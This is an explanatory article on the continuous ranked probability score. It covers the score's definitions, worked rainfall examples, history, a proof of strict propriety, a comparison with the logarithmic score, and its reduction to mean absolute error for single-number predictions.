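# The continuous ranked probability score: scoring predicted distributions and single predictions on one scale

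## What is the continuous ranked probability score?

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well a predicted probability distribution for a numerical quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the price of a house, fits the value that then occurs. The score is a single penalty, so lower is better, and it is zero only if the prediction put all its probability on the value that occurred. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most commonly used score for probabilistic forecasts of real-valued outcomes. It has spread from weather forecasting into machine learning, partly because it scores models that output one number and models that output a distribution on the same scale.

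### Predictive distributions and scoring rules

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution that a model outputs for an unknown quantity, given its input. Its target is the true posterior, which is the distribution of the quantity that the data-generating process implies given the observed input. One way to represent a predictive distribution is by its cumulative distribution function (CDF), $F(z)$, which gives the probability that the quantity is at most $z$. The CDF rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases.

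Many models don't give a formula for $F$. Instead, they produce a finite set of samples, called an ensemble, that represents the distribution. For example, a weather centre runs its simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions, or a generative model draws many samples. The CDF of an ensemble is a step function that rises by $1/m$ at each of its $m$ samples. A point prediction, which is a single number, can also be treated as a distribution with all its probability on that number.

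A scoring rule assigns a number to a predictive distribution and an observed value. One outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since a wet day does not prove that a 10% chance of rain was wrong. Analysts therefore judge forecasts by the expected score, which is the average score over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, and estimate it by averaging over many cases. A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution has the lowest expected score, and strictly proper if no other distribution matches it.

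Plausible rules can fail this test. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss one that adds the squared error of the predicted mean to the predicted variance, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster knows the true distribution, which has variance $\sigma^2$. If she reports it honestly, her expected score is $2\sigma^2$, with $\sigma^2$ from the error and $\sigma^2$ from the variance she stated. If she reports only the mean, with no spread, her expected score is $\sigma^2$, so she does better by hiding her uncertainty. The CRPS is strictly proper, at least among distributions with a finite mean, so hiding her uncertainty would make her expected score worse.

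Predictive distributions can also be described by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster said 30%. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. A forecast can be calibrated without being very sharp. In a revised version of their report, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) mention a forecast for the highest temperature in Seattle on 4 July that smooths the local historical record for that date. It is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, because it is the same in a heatwave as in a cold spell. They say forecasters should aim for as much sharpness as calibration allows.

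### A Brier score at every threshold

Suppose an ensemble of three samples predicts 2, 4 and 9 millimetres of rain, and 5 millimetres fall. Pick any threshold $z$. The ensemble implies a probability $F(z)$ that the rainfall will be at most $z$, and afterwards that event has either happened or not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, grades a probability for a yes-or-no event by its squared distance from the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds:

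$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here $y$ is the observed value, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is a step that equals 0 for thresholds $z$ below $y$ and 1 from $y$ upwards. In the rainfall example, the staircase and the step are equal below 2 and above 9, so the score is the sum over the three stretches in between.

| Thresholds (mm) | Predicted $F(z)$ | Step at 5 | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
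|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 4 to 5 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 1 | 0.444 |
| 5 to 9 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 4 | 0.444 |

The total is 10/9, or 1.111 millimetres. The millimetre between 4 and 5 adds as much to the total as the four millimetres above 5, because there the ensemble gave a probability of two thirds to something that did not happen.

The squaring is easy to overlook. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (Ruparell et al., 2025), a memo written for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes the score as the area between the two curves, although its formula squares the gap. Without the squaring, the area in the example is 2.667, which is the average distance of the samples from 5. If the score were that area, a forecaster would do best on average by reporting only the median.

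If the quantity can only be 0 or 1, the CRPS is the Brier score. A prediction that gives probability $p$ to the value 1 has $F(z)=1-p$ for every threshold from 0 up to 1. Over that interval, the gap between $F$ and the step is $p$ if the outcome $y$ is 0 and $1-p$ if it is 1. The interval has length one, so the integral of the squared gap is $(p-y)^2$.

"Ranked" in the name refers to ordered categories. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to the Python library scoringrules, gives an example with three categories, in which the third occurs. One forecaster puts all the probability on the first category and another puts it all on the second. Summing the Brier scores of the separate categories gives both the same penalty, though the second forecaster comes closer. The older ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities instead, and gives the first forecaster a penalty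 of 2 and the second a penalty of 1. As the categories on a number line become finer, the sum over categories becomes the integral above.

This sensitivity to distance distinguishes the CRPS from its best-known alternative, the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the observed value. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it depends only on the density at that value, so placing a lot of probability just beside it does not improve the score.

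### Average error minus half the spread

The same score has a second expression, which needs no CDF:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the predictive distribution. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the observed value. The other expectation, $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, is the Gini mean difference, a measure of how far apart two draws typically lie. For an ensemble $x_1,\dots,x_m$, Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give the version that one can compute directly:

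$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m|y-x_k|\;-\;\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{j,k=1}^m|x_k-x_j|$$

The samples 2, 4 and 9 are 3, 1 and 4 away from the observed 5, an average of 2.667. The three pairs of samples are 2, 7 and 5 apart. The double sum counts each pair in both orders and each sample once against itself, at distance zero, so it comes to 28. Dividing 28 by 18 gives 1.556. The score is 2.667 − 1.556 = 1.111, as before.

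An absurdly wide ensemble does not get an excellent score, although Ruparell and colleagues raise the worry that subtracting the spread might allow this. If two samples lie at a distance $w$ on either side of the observed value, the average error is $w$ and half the Gini mean difference is $w/2$. The score is therefore $w/2$, which grows with the width. The subtraction also cannot make the score negative, because the score is equal to the integral of a square.

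A prediction gets its lowest score when the outcome equals its median, because only the average error in the expression depends on $y$, and the average distance to a set of values is smallest at their median. The median of the rainfall ensemble is 4 millimetres, so its lowest possible score is 2.333 − 1.556 = 0.778, which it would have received had 4 millimetres fallen. If the prediction is a single number, the spread term is zero and the score equals the absolute error.

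### Quantile losses, averaged over all levels

The third expression works with quantiles. The quantile of a distribution at level $\tau$ is the value $q$ that the quantity stays at or below with probability $\tau$; the median is the quantile at level 0.5. The quantile loss charges $\tau(y-q)$ if the outcome lies above $q$ and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ if it lies below. At level 0.9, falling short by one unit therefore costs nine times as much as overshooting by one. Twice the average of this loss over all levels is the CRPS:

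$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{y\le q_\tau\}-\tau\bigr)\,(q_\tau-y)\,d\tau$$

where $q_\tau$ is the quantile of $F$ at level $\tau$. So a low CRPS means that the quantiles do well on average across all levels, from the extreme low tail to the extreme high one.

For an ensemble, the sorted samples act as quantiles at evenly spaced levels, which are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 for three samples. The losses for 2, 4 and 9 are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.667, and twice their average is again 1.111. Jordan and colleagues use this form in their software because the double sum over pairs is slow for large ensembles. Ten thousand samples make a hundred million ordered pairs, and sorting the samples takes far less work than summing over those pairs.

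### Unit, formula and sign

The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being predicted, such as millimetres for rain or degrees for temperature, because probabilities have no unit and the integral runs over values of the quantity. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every score by 100, so a CRPS of 1.1 is neither good nor bad by itself. It becomes informative when compared with another model's score on the same cases.

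For many standard distributions the integral has an exact solution. If the prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\omega=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ is the distance of the outcome from the mean in standard deviations, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[\omega\,(2\Phi(\omega)-1)+2\varphi(\omega)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

with $\Phi$ the CDF and $\varphi$ the density of the standard normal distribution. An outcome exactly at the mean gives about $0.23\sigma$, and an outcome two standard deviations away about $1.45\sigma$. Even a perfectly centred prediction pays something for its width.

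The sign convention varies between papers. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front of the integral, so higher scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work uses the opposite convention, in which lower scores are better. They also point out that "score" has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, the gradient of the logarithm of a density. This is the meaning used in "score-based" generative models.

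### From paying experts to training models

The CRPS grew out of a practical problem in decision analysis, which was how to pay people for stating probabilities so that they do best by being honest. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. They find the first clear statement of what it means for a rule to be proper in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

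Much of the early work on scoring rules concerned single events or lists of categories. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, wanted a rule for a whole distribution over the number line. They objected that existing rules for that case were sensitive to the density at the exact value that occurred and not to the probability nearby. In their method, the experimenter secretly picks a threshold $u$ and pays the subject by a scoring rule for the yes-or-no event that the quantity is at most $u$. A subject who does not know $u$ can do no better than to state her true CDF everywhere. Her payment would still depend on an arbitrary choice of $u$, so Matheson and Winkler integrated the payment over all thresholds. With Brier's quadratic rule and equal weight on every threshold, the result is the CRPS, with the sign reversed because it is a payment.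 An experimenter especially interested in some range of values could put more weight there.

They built another family of rules out of quantiles, modeled on the "newsboy problem", in which a seller must decide how many papers to order when an unsold copy and a missed sale cost different amounts. The two families, which they called "completely different", do differ as a whole, but they overlap at the CRPS. Weighting all quantile levels equally gives the CRPS, apart from a constant factor and a term that depends only on the outcome.

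The journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (Matheson and Winkler, 1976), became the standard reference. Matheson and Winkler may not have been the first to propose the score. In a footnote to the 1973 report, they acknowledged that a colleague named Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule in a different way. In slides from September 2004, Gneiting still described the score's origins as "unclear" and listed papers from 1977 and 1985 alongside theirs.

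For years few people used the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery blamed a shortage of exact formulas, which had left analysts to evaluate the integral numerically. Interest revived among meteorologists around 2000, when Hans Hersbach showed how to split the average CRPS of an ensemble forecast into interpretable parts. In a 2005 version of their paper, Gneiting and Raftery suggested that the CRPS "might serve as a standard score" for real-valued quantities. The paper, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in March 2007, and later work on the score usually starts from it.

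Leutbecher and Haiden report in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* that the score now helps guide the development of the forecasting system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Ruparell and colleagues expect machine learning to make the score even more important. Unlike a simulation built on physical equations, a learned model may not respect constraints such as the conservation of water, so its forecasts need more testing.

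Machine learning researchers also use the CRPS as a training objective. Waghmare and Ziegel describe choosing the model parameters that minimise the average score over the training data. Strict propriety ensures that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the minimum lies at the true conditional distribution. The European Centre has trained an ensemble weather model on a loss of this kind. Others use the CRPS to compare models of different types. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) ranks weather models by their mean CRPS, after a statistical step that converts each model's output into a predictive distribution.

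## Why does only the true distribution minimise the expected score?

Ranking models by their CRPS or training them on it relies on the score being strictly proper. To prove that it is, let the outcome $Y$ come from a true distribution with CDF $G$, and let $F$ be the predicted CDF.

### The proof

Fix one threshold $z$. The prediction gives probability $F(z)$ to the event that the outcome is at most $z$, and the event's true probability is $G(z)$. If the event happens, the squared gap between the predicted CDF and the step is $(1-F)^2$, and if it does not, the squared gap is $F^2$. The expected squared gap is therefore

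$$G(1-F)^2+(1-G)F^2=F^2-2FG+G=(F-G)^2+G(1-G)$$

where the last step adds and subtracts $G^2$. Only the term $(F-G)^2$ depends on the prediction, and it is smallest when $F(z)=G(z)$.

The CRPS integrates the squared gap over all thresholds. Because squares are never negative, averaging over outcomes and integrating over thresholds give the same result in either order:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}(F-G)^2\,dz+\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}G(1-G)\,dz$$

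The integral of $(F-G)^2$ is the divergence between prediction and truth. It is zero if $F=G$, and strict propriety also requires it to be positive for every other $F$. A difference at a single isolated threshold would not change the integral, but CDFs are continuous from the right, so two that differ at some $z$ also differ on a short interval just above it. This makes the integral positive. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) splits the expected score in the same way.

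The other integral depends only on the truth, so the forecaster cannot change it. Statisticians call it the entropy of the score. It equals half the Gini mean difference of $G$, which is the expected distance between two independent draws $Y$ and $Y'$ from the truth. That distance is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate the draws, and a given threshold separates them with probability $2G(1-G)$. Integrating over thresholds gives $\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|=2\int G(1-G)\,dz$.

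Suppose that rainfall is truly 2, 4 or 9 millimetres, with probability one third each. The irreducible term is 1.556 millimetres, the same as the spread term of the rainfall ensemble above. A forecaster who predicts 2, 4 or 6 millimetres with equal probability has the correct CDF everywhere except between 6 and 9, where hers is 1 and the true CDF is 2/3. Her divergence is 3 × 1/9 = 0.333, so her expected score is 1.889.

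### When the mean is infinite

The irreducible term is finite only if the true distribution has a finite first moment, meaning that $\mathbb{E}|Y|$ is finite. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no finite first moment. Its probability of exceeding a large $z$ shrinks only like $1/z$, and the integral of $1/z$ grows without limit. If the truth is a Cauchy distribution, every prediction, including the correct one, has an infinite expected score, so all predictions tie for the minimum. This is why Gneiting and Raftery call the CRPS proper for all distributions on the number line but strictly proper only for those with a finite first moment. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) also warns that the expected score may be infinite. *Scoring rule nets* (2024), which applies the CRPS to conditional distributions of several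 variables, assumes a finite first moment to keep the correct prediction's score finite.

The divergence can be finite even when the irreducible term is infinite. For example, two Cauchy distributions centred one unit apart have a finite, positive divergence. An analyst could therefore still tell them apart by averaging the case-by-case difference between their scores, although neither average score would converge.

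### Why subtract exactly half the spread?

The CRPS is also the average error $\mathbb{E}|X-y|$ minus half the spread $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$. Without the spread term, a prediction's expected score would be $\mathbb{E}|X-Y|$, the expected error of a random draw from it, and a forecaster would do best by putting all her probability on the median of the true distribution. For any fixed number $x$, the expected error $\mathbb{E}|x-Y|$ is lowest at that median. A prediction with some spread averages this error over several values of $x$, so it cannot do better than the median alone. In the rainfall example, she would score 3.111 millimetres on average by reporting the true distribution and 2.333 by reporting only the median.

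Now subtract the spread multiplied by a factor $c$. At a single threshold the expected penalty becomes

$$F(1-G)+G(1-F)-2c\,F(1-F)$$

For positive $c$ this is a quadratic in $F$, with its minimum at $F=\tfrac12+(G-\tfrac12)/(2c)$. When $c=\tfrac12$, the minimum is at $F=G$. A smaller $c$ pushes every probability away from one half, so the best prediction is overconfident. At $c=0.4$, the best prediction is the true distribution with the lowest and highest tenths of probability cut off.

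A larger factor pulls probabilities towards one half. At $c=0.6$ the formula gives $F=1/12$ at every threshold below the possible outcomes, however low, which no CDF can satisfy. A forecaster can get close by placing a twelfth of her probability very far out on each side. The further out she places it, the lower her expected penalty, without limit.

The effect is milder when the predictions are restricted to normal distributions centred on the true mean. If the truth is standard normal and the prediction has standard deviation $s$, the average error is proportional to $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ and the spread to $\sqrt2\,s$, with the same constant of proportionality. The expected penalty is lowest at $s=\sqrt{2c^2/(1-2c^2)}$.

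| Factor $c$ | Best $s$ for a centred normal prediction | Best prediction of any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A point at the median |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | The truth without its outer tenths |
| 0.5 | 1 | The truth |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | None, since the penalty has no lower limit |

The factor can be wrong without anyone noticing when a model's distribution is represented by samples. The ensemble formula includes each sample's distance to itself, which is zero, and this lowers the average spread. With $m$ independent samples, the effective factor is $\tfrac12(1-1/m)$, which is 0.4 for five samples. A model trained on five samples at a time therefore scores best by drawing them from a distribution that is too narrow. Waghmare and Ziegel give an unbiased version that leaves out the self-comparisons, dividing the double sum by $2m(m-1)$ instead of $2m^2$.

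Subtracting half the spread makes the score proper, and using absolute distances makes it strictly proper. With squared distances, the expected error of a draw is the squared error of the predicted mean plus the predicted variance, which is the improper rule from the previous section. Half of $\mathbb{E}(X-X')^2$ is the variance, so subtracting it leaves only the squared error of the mean. Bach and colleagues show that this score is proper but not strictly proper, because every prediction with the right mean has the same expected score. Raising the distances to any power strictly between 0 and 2 avoids this problem.

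### Uncertainty curves and their tangents

The argument is an instance of a general theorem, which is easiest to picture for a single yes-or-no event. Suppose the event has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$. A forecaster who reports $p=q$ has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which traces an arch as $q$ runs from 0 to 1. If she instead keeps $p$ fixed while $q$ varies, her expected score is $p^2+(1-2p)q$, a straight line in $q$. The line touches the arch at $q=p$ and lies $(p-q)^2$ above it everywhere else. Because the arch curves throughout, each tangent touches it only once, so any forecast other than $q$ has a higher expected score.

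Gneiting and Raftery proved that, for any kind of outcome, proper scoring rules are essentially all of this form. They treat scores as rewards, so their curve is convex. With lower scores better, Waghmare and Ziegel write the result with a concave function $H$, which measures the uncertainty in a distribution $P$:

$$S(P,y)=H(P)+h_P(y)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\,h_P(X)$$

Here $h_P$ is the slope of $H$ at $P$, so the right-hand side is a tangent. If $H$ is concave, its tangents lie on or above it, which means the score is proper. Conversely, if a score is proper, $H$ is the minimum of the expected scores over all predictions. For any fixed prediction the expected score is linear in the true distribution, so $H$ is concave. The score is strictly proper exactly when $H$ is strictly concave. The theorem covers scores for which $H$ is finite, so applying it to the CRPS requires the same condition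 on the first moment. McCarthy's 1956 paper contained a version for finite lists of outcomes.

For the CRPS, $H$ is half the Gini mean difference. Mixing two distributions $F$ and $G$ in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ gives an $H$ that exceeds the weighted average of their separate values by $\lambda(1-\lambda)\int(F-G)^2\,dz$, which is positive whenever $F$ and $G$ differ. If $H$ were the variance, the excess would be $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times the squared difference of the means. This is zero for distributions with equal means, which is why the squared error of the mean cannot distinguish them. By the theorem, any other strictly concave measure of uncertainty with well-defined tangents also generates a strictly proper score.

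The divergence was already familiar to statisticians under other names. It is the square of the Cramér distance between two distributions. Written with draws $X$ from the prediction and $Y$ from the truth, it is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}(F-G)^2\,dz=\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

The squared energy distance, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, is twice this divergence. Minimising the expected CRPS therefore minimises both distances between the prediction and the truth. The square root of the divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, and swapping the prediction and the truth leaves the divergence unchanged. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, only scores built like the CRPS, as an average dissimilarity minus half the spread, have this symmetry.

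### One case, many cases and many inputs

Strict propriety is a statement about expected scores, and on a single day a wrong forecast can easily win. The rainfall forecaster who predicts 2, 4 and 6 beats the truth on most days:

| Rainfall (mm) | Score of the true distribution | Score of 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.444 | 1.111 |
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.444 |
| 9 | 2.444 | 4.111 |
| Average | 1.556 | 1.889 |

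She scores better on two days out of three, but loses more on the third than she gains on the other two. Over ten independent days she still has the better average score about one time in ten, and over thirty days about one time in eighty.

A model usually receives an input $x$, such as today's weather map, and has to match the true posterior $G_x$ for that input. Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, write the excess of a model's expected score over the best possible one as

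$$\mathbb{E}_X\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}(F_X-G_X)^2\,dz$$

This is zero only if the prediction is right for all inputs except a set with total probability zero. A model that reproduces the overall distribution of outcomes but ignores an informative input therefore does not reach zero. A mistake confined to inputs that occur once in a thousand cases has a weight of one thousandth. Inputs that never occur in the population have no weight, so a good expected score does not guarantee good predictions if the model is later used on different inputs.

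The irreducible term also varies with the input, so it can be used to decide when a model should not predict. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, study models that may decline to predict in a fixed share of cases. They show that a model achieves the lowest expected CRPS on the remaining cases by declining where the irreducible term, half the Gini mean difference of the true posterior, is above a threshold. These are the cases in which even a perfect prediction would score badly.

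In practice, a developer minimises the average score over finite data, and only among the distributions that the model can represent. Dombry and Zaoui (2024) show that, for a model with $K$ adjustable parameters and $n$ training cases, the expected score exceeds the best that the model could reach by at most the order of $\sqrt{K\log n/n}$, if the outcomes have light tails and the predictions change smoothly with the parameters. If the model cannot represent the true distribution, more data only brings training nearer to the closest distribution that it can represent, as measured by the divergence, and a different strictly proper score may lead to a different one. When several quantities are predicted together, the sum of their separate CRPS values is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores how the quantities depend on each other.

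### The logarithmic score and the order of wrong predictions

For the logarithmic score, the divergence between prediction and truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\int g\log(g/f)\,dz$, where $f$ is the predicted density and $g$ the true one. Swapping $f$ and $g$ generally changes its value. The logarithmic score can identify a Cauchy distribution because it doesn't require the distribution to have a finite mean. José Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, it is essentially the only proper score that depends on the prediction only through the density at the value that occurred.

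The logarithm is essential because a forecaster rewarded with the density itself would do best by exaggerating the peak. In Gneiting and Raftery's example, the true distribution is standard normal, but predicting a uniform distribution between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ gives a higher average reward than predicting the truth whenever $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.83.

Strictly proper scores all rank the true distribution first, but they can rank other predictions differently. Suppose that a water level is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 metre. Anna predicts a uniform distribution from 0 to 0.9 metres. Ben allows the whole range but favours high levels, with density $2z$ at level $z$. Under the CRPS, Anna's divergence from the truth is 1/300 of a metre and Ben's is 1/30. Under the logarithmic score, Ben's divergence is 0.307 and Anna's is infinite, because one outcome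 in ten falls where she gave no probability. The logarithmic score gives the more useful ranking if levels above 0.9 metres flood the town, and the CRPS does if small errors in level matter little. Collecting more data does not resolve the disagreement, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, so an analyst has to choose a score that suits the use.

Two quite different mistakes can also raise the expected CRPS by the same amount. If a third forecaster leans towards low levels just as strongly as Ben leans towards high ones, her divergence is also 1/30. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) states the general result that the score does not distinguish between predictions whose CDFs have the same total squared error.

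Bernardo thought it was a virtue that the logarithmic score depends only on the density at the outcome, since a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability given to a small interval around the true value. Atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for probability placed near the outcome. When people record outcomes as a limited set of values, forecasters can improve their logarithmic scores by putting narrow spikes of density on those values, a problem that emerged in a 2005 prediction competition. Such spikes barely improve the CRPS, because moving a little probability a short distance barely changes the CDF. The logarithmic score also cannot grade a point prediction, which has no density, but the CRPS can because it needs only the CDF.

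## How does the score become the absolute error for a single-number prediction?

Suppose a model predicts 4 millimetres of rain and says nothing about its uncertainty. As a distribution, this prediction has all its probability on 4, so its CDF is 0 below 4 and 1 from 4 upwards. If 5 millimetres fall, the predicted step and the observed step differ only between 4 and 5. The gap there is 1, its square is also 1, and the integral is the length of the stretch, which is 1 millimetre. For any point prediction $x$ and outcome $y$,

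$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz=|x-y|$$

because the integrand is 1 between $x$ and $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The squaring, which matters so much for a spread-out prediction, has no effect on a gap that is always 0 or 1.

The expectation form gives the same answer, since every draw from a point mass at $x$ is $|x-y|$ from the outcome $y$ and the spread term is zero.

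The average CRPS over many cases of a model that outputs single numbers is therefore its mean absolute error (MAE), a standard measure in regression. Gneiting and Raftery concluded that the score can be used to compare deterministic and probabilistic forecasts directly. In the rainfall example, the single prediction of 4 scores 1 and the ensemble of 2, 4 and 9 scores 1.111, so the single prediction has the better score on that day.

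Only the absolute error can be compared directly with a CRPS. Many papers report a root-mean-square error instead, which is about 25% higher than the mean absolute error if a model's errors are normally distributed around zero.

### The median is the best single number

Let the outcome have the true CDF $G$, and raise the prediction $x$ by a tiny amount. The error grows by that amount for all outcomes at or below $x$, which have probability $G(x)$, and shrinks by the same amount for all outcomes above. The expected error therefore changes at the rate

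$$G(x)-(1-G(x))=2G(x)-1$$

The expected absolute error of a prediction $x$ falls while $G(x)$ is below one half and rises once $G(x)$ is above it, so the median minimizes it. If $G$ equals one half over an interval, every number in the interval is a median and gives the same minimum error.

The mean minimises the expected squared error instead. Statisticians say that the squared error is "consistent" for the mean and the absolute error for the median. The mean and median are equal for a symmetric distribution but usually differ for a skewed one. Suppose a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, so short waits are common and long ones rare. The expected absolute error of predicting $x$ hours is $x-1+2e^{-x}$.

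| Prediction | Expected CRPS (hours) |
|---|---|
| The mean, 1 hour | 0.736 |
| The median, 0.693 hours | 0.693 |
| The true distribution | 0.500 |

A regression model trained on squared error learns the mean. Even if it does so perfectly, its score in this example is 6% higher than that of a model that predicts the median. If the logarithm of the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1, which gives a longer tail, the difference is 12%. Part of such a model's score therefore reflects its training objective rather than how well it learned. Training on absolute error removes that part.

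### Between one and two times the score of the true distribution

The median still has a worse expected score than the true distribution, as strict propriety requires, but its score is at most twice as large. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the true distribution and $q_{0.5}$ is its median, the true distribution's expected score is half the Gini mean difference, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$, and the median's is $\mathbb{E}|Y-q_{0.5}|$. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so its score cannot exceed $\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$.

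The triangle inequality gives one side of the bound. Going from $Y$ to $Y'$ by way of the median is never shorter than going directly, so

$$|Y-Y'|\le|Y-q_{0.5}|+|q_{0.5}-Y'|$$

The two terms on the right have the same expectation, so taking expectations and halving shows that the median scores at least as high as the true distribution.

For the other side, hold $Y'$ at some value $x$. No single number has a lower expected error than the median, so $\mathbb{E}|Y-q_{0.5}|\le\mathbb{E}|Y-x|$. This is true of every $x$, so it remains true after averaging over the values that $Y'$ can take. Together,

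$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}|Y-q_{0.5}|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

The best point prediction therefore scores between one and two times as much as the true distribution. The ratio depends on the distribution's shape but not its width, because stretching the distribution multiplies both scores by the same factor.

| True distribution | Best point prediction | True distribution's score | Ratio |
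|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (scale 1) | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1.39 |
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 0.798 | 0.564 | 1.41 |
| Uniform (0 to 1) | 0.250 | 0.167 | 1.50 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.00 |

The Laplace distribution has a sharper central peak and heavier tails than the normal. The ratio reaches 2 only when there are two equally likely values, because that is the only case where every possible outcome is a median. A model that predicts a single number must then choose one of the two values or a number between them, and all of these choices get the same average score.

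At the other end, the ratio approaches 1 when the outcome is almost always the same. Suppose the outcome is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and the event has a probability $p$ below one half. Predicting 0 every time gives an expected score of $p$, and stating the true probability gives $p(1-p)$, so the ratio is $1/(1-p)$. For an event that happens one time in a hundred, knowing the true probability improves the score by only 1%. Very heavy tails have a similar effect. For a Pareto distribution, a common model for incomes and insurance losses, the ratio is 1.17 if the chance of exceeding $z$ falls like $z^{-1.5}$.

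The bound holds for each input separately, so it also holds for averages over inputs. It therefore provides two checks when a regression model and a generative model receive the same inputs. If the regression model's MAE is more than twice the generative model's CRPS, the regression model is not predicting the true medians. If the generative model's CRPS is higher than the regression model's MAE, the generative model is not predicting the true distributions. Both checks assume that the generative model's CRPS is exact and that there are enough test cases for chance to have little effect on the averages.

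Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, made this kind of comparison within a single model. A random forest averages many decision trees, and it can predict a distribution by weighting the outcomes in its training data. Koster and Krüger scored both this distribution and its median alone on 18 data sets. The median scored worse on most of them, as expected if the distribution is reasonably accurate. It scored better on a data set of Brazilian house prices, which they attribute to very low uncertainty in the prices. The true distribution never scores worse on average than its own median, so the forest had probably spread its weights too widely there. Keeping only the ten largest weights for each prediction reduced the CRPS on that data set by 22%.

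### A few draws in place of the whole distribution

Scoring a generative model's $m$ draws as if they were the whole predictive distribution, as in the rainfall example, gives the plug-in estimate. As noted earlier, the self-comparisons make its spread term too small, so the score is too high. Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, give the size of the error. If the draws are independent and come from $F$,

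$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{plug-in estimate}\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)+\frac1m\cdot\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are draws from $F$. If $F$ is the true distribution, the first term on the right also equals half the Gini mean difference, so the estimate is too high by a factor of $(m+1)/m$. One draw from a perfect model therefore scores twice as much as the full distribution, on average. This is the upper limit of the bound above, so the best point prediction never does worse than a single random draw and usually does better.

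For a standard normal outcome, the best point prediction scores 0.798. A perfect generative model scores worse with two draws (0.846) but better with three (0.752).

| Number of values $m$ | Random draws from the true distribution | Values placed at the best quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.128 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.636 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.599 |
| 5 | 0.677 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.621 | 0.568 |
| No limit | 0.564 | 0.564 |

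A perfect model beats the best point prediction once its number of draws, $m$, exceeds $1/(r-1)$, where $r$ is the ratio in the earlier table. It needs three draws for an exponential or uniform outcome and four for a Laplace outcome. For the event that happens one time in a hundred, it needs a hundred draws to beat a model that always predicts 0.

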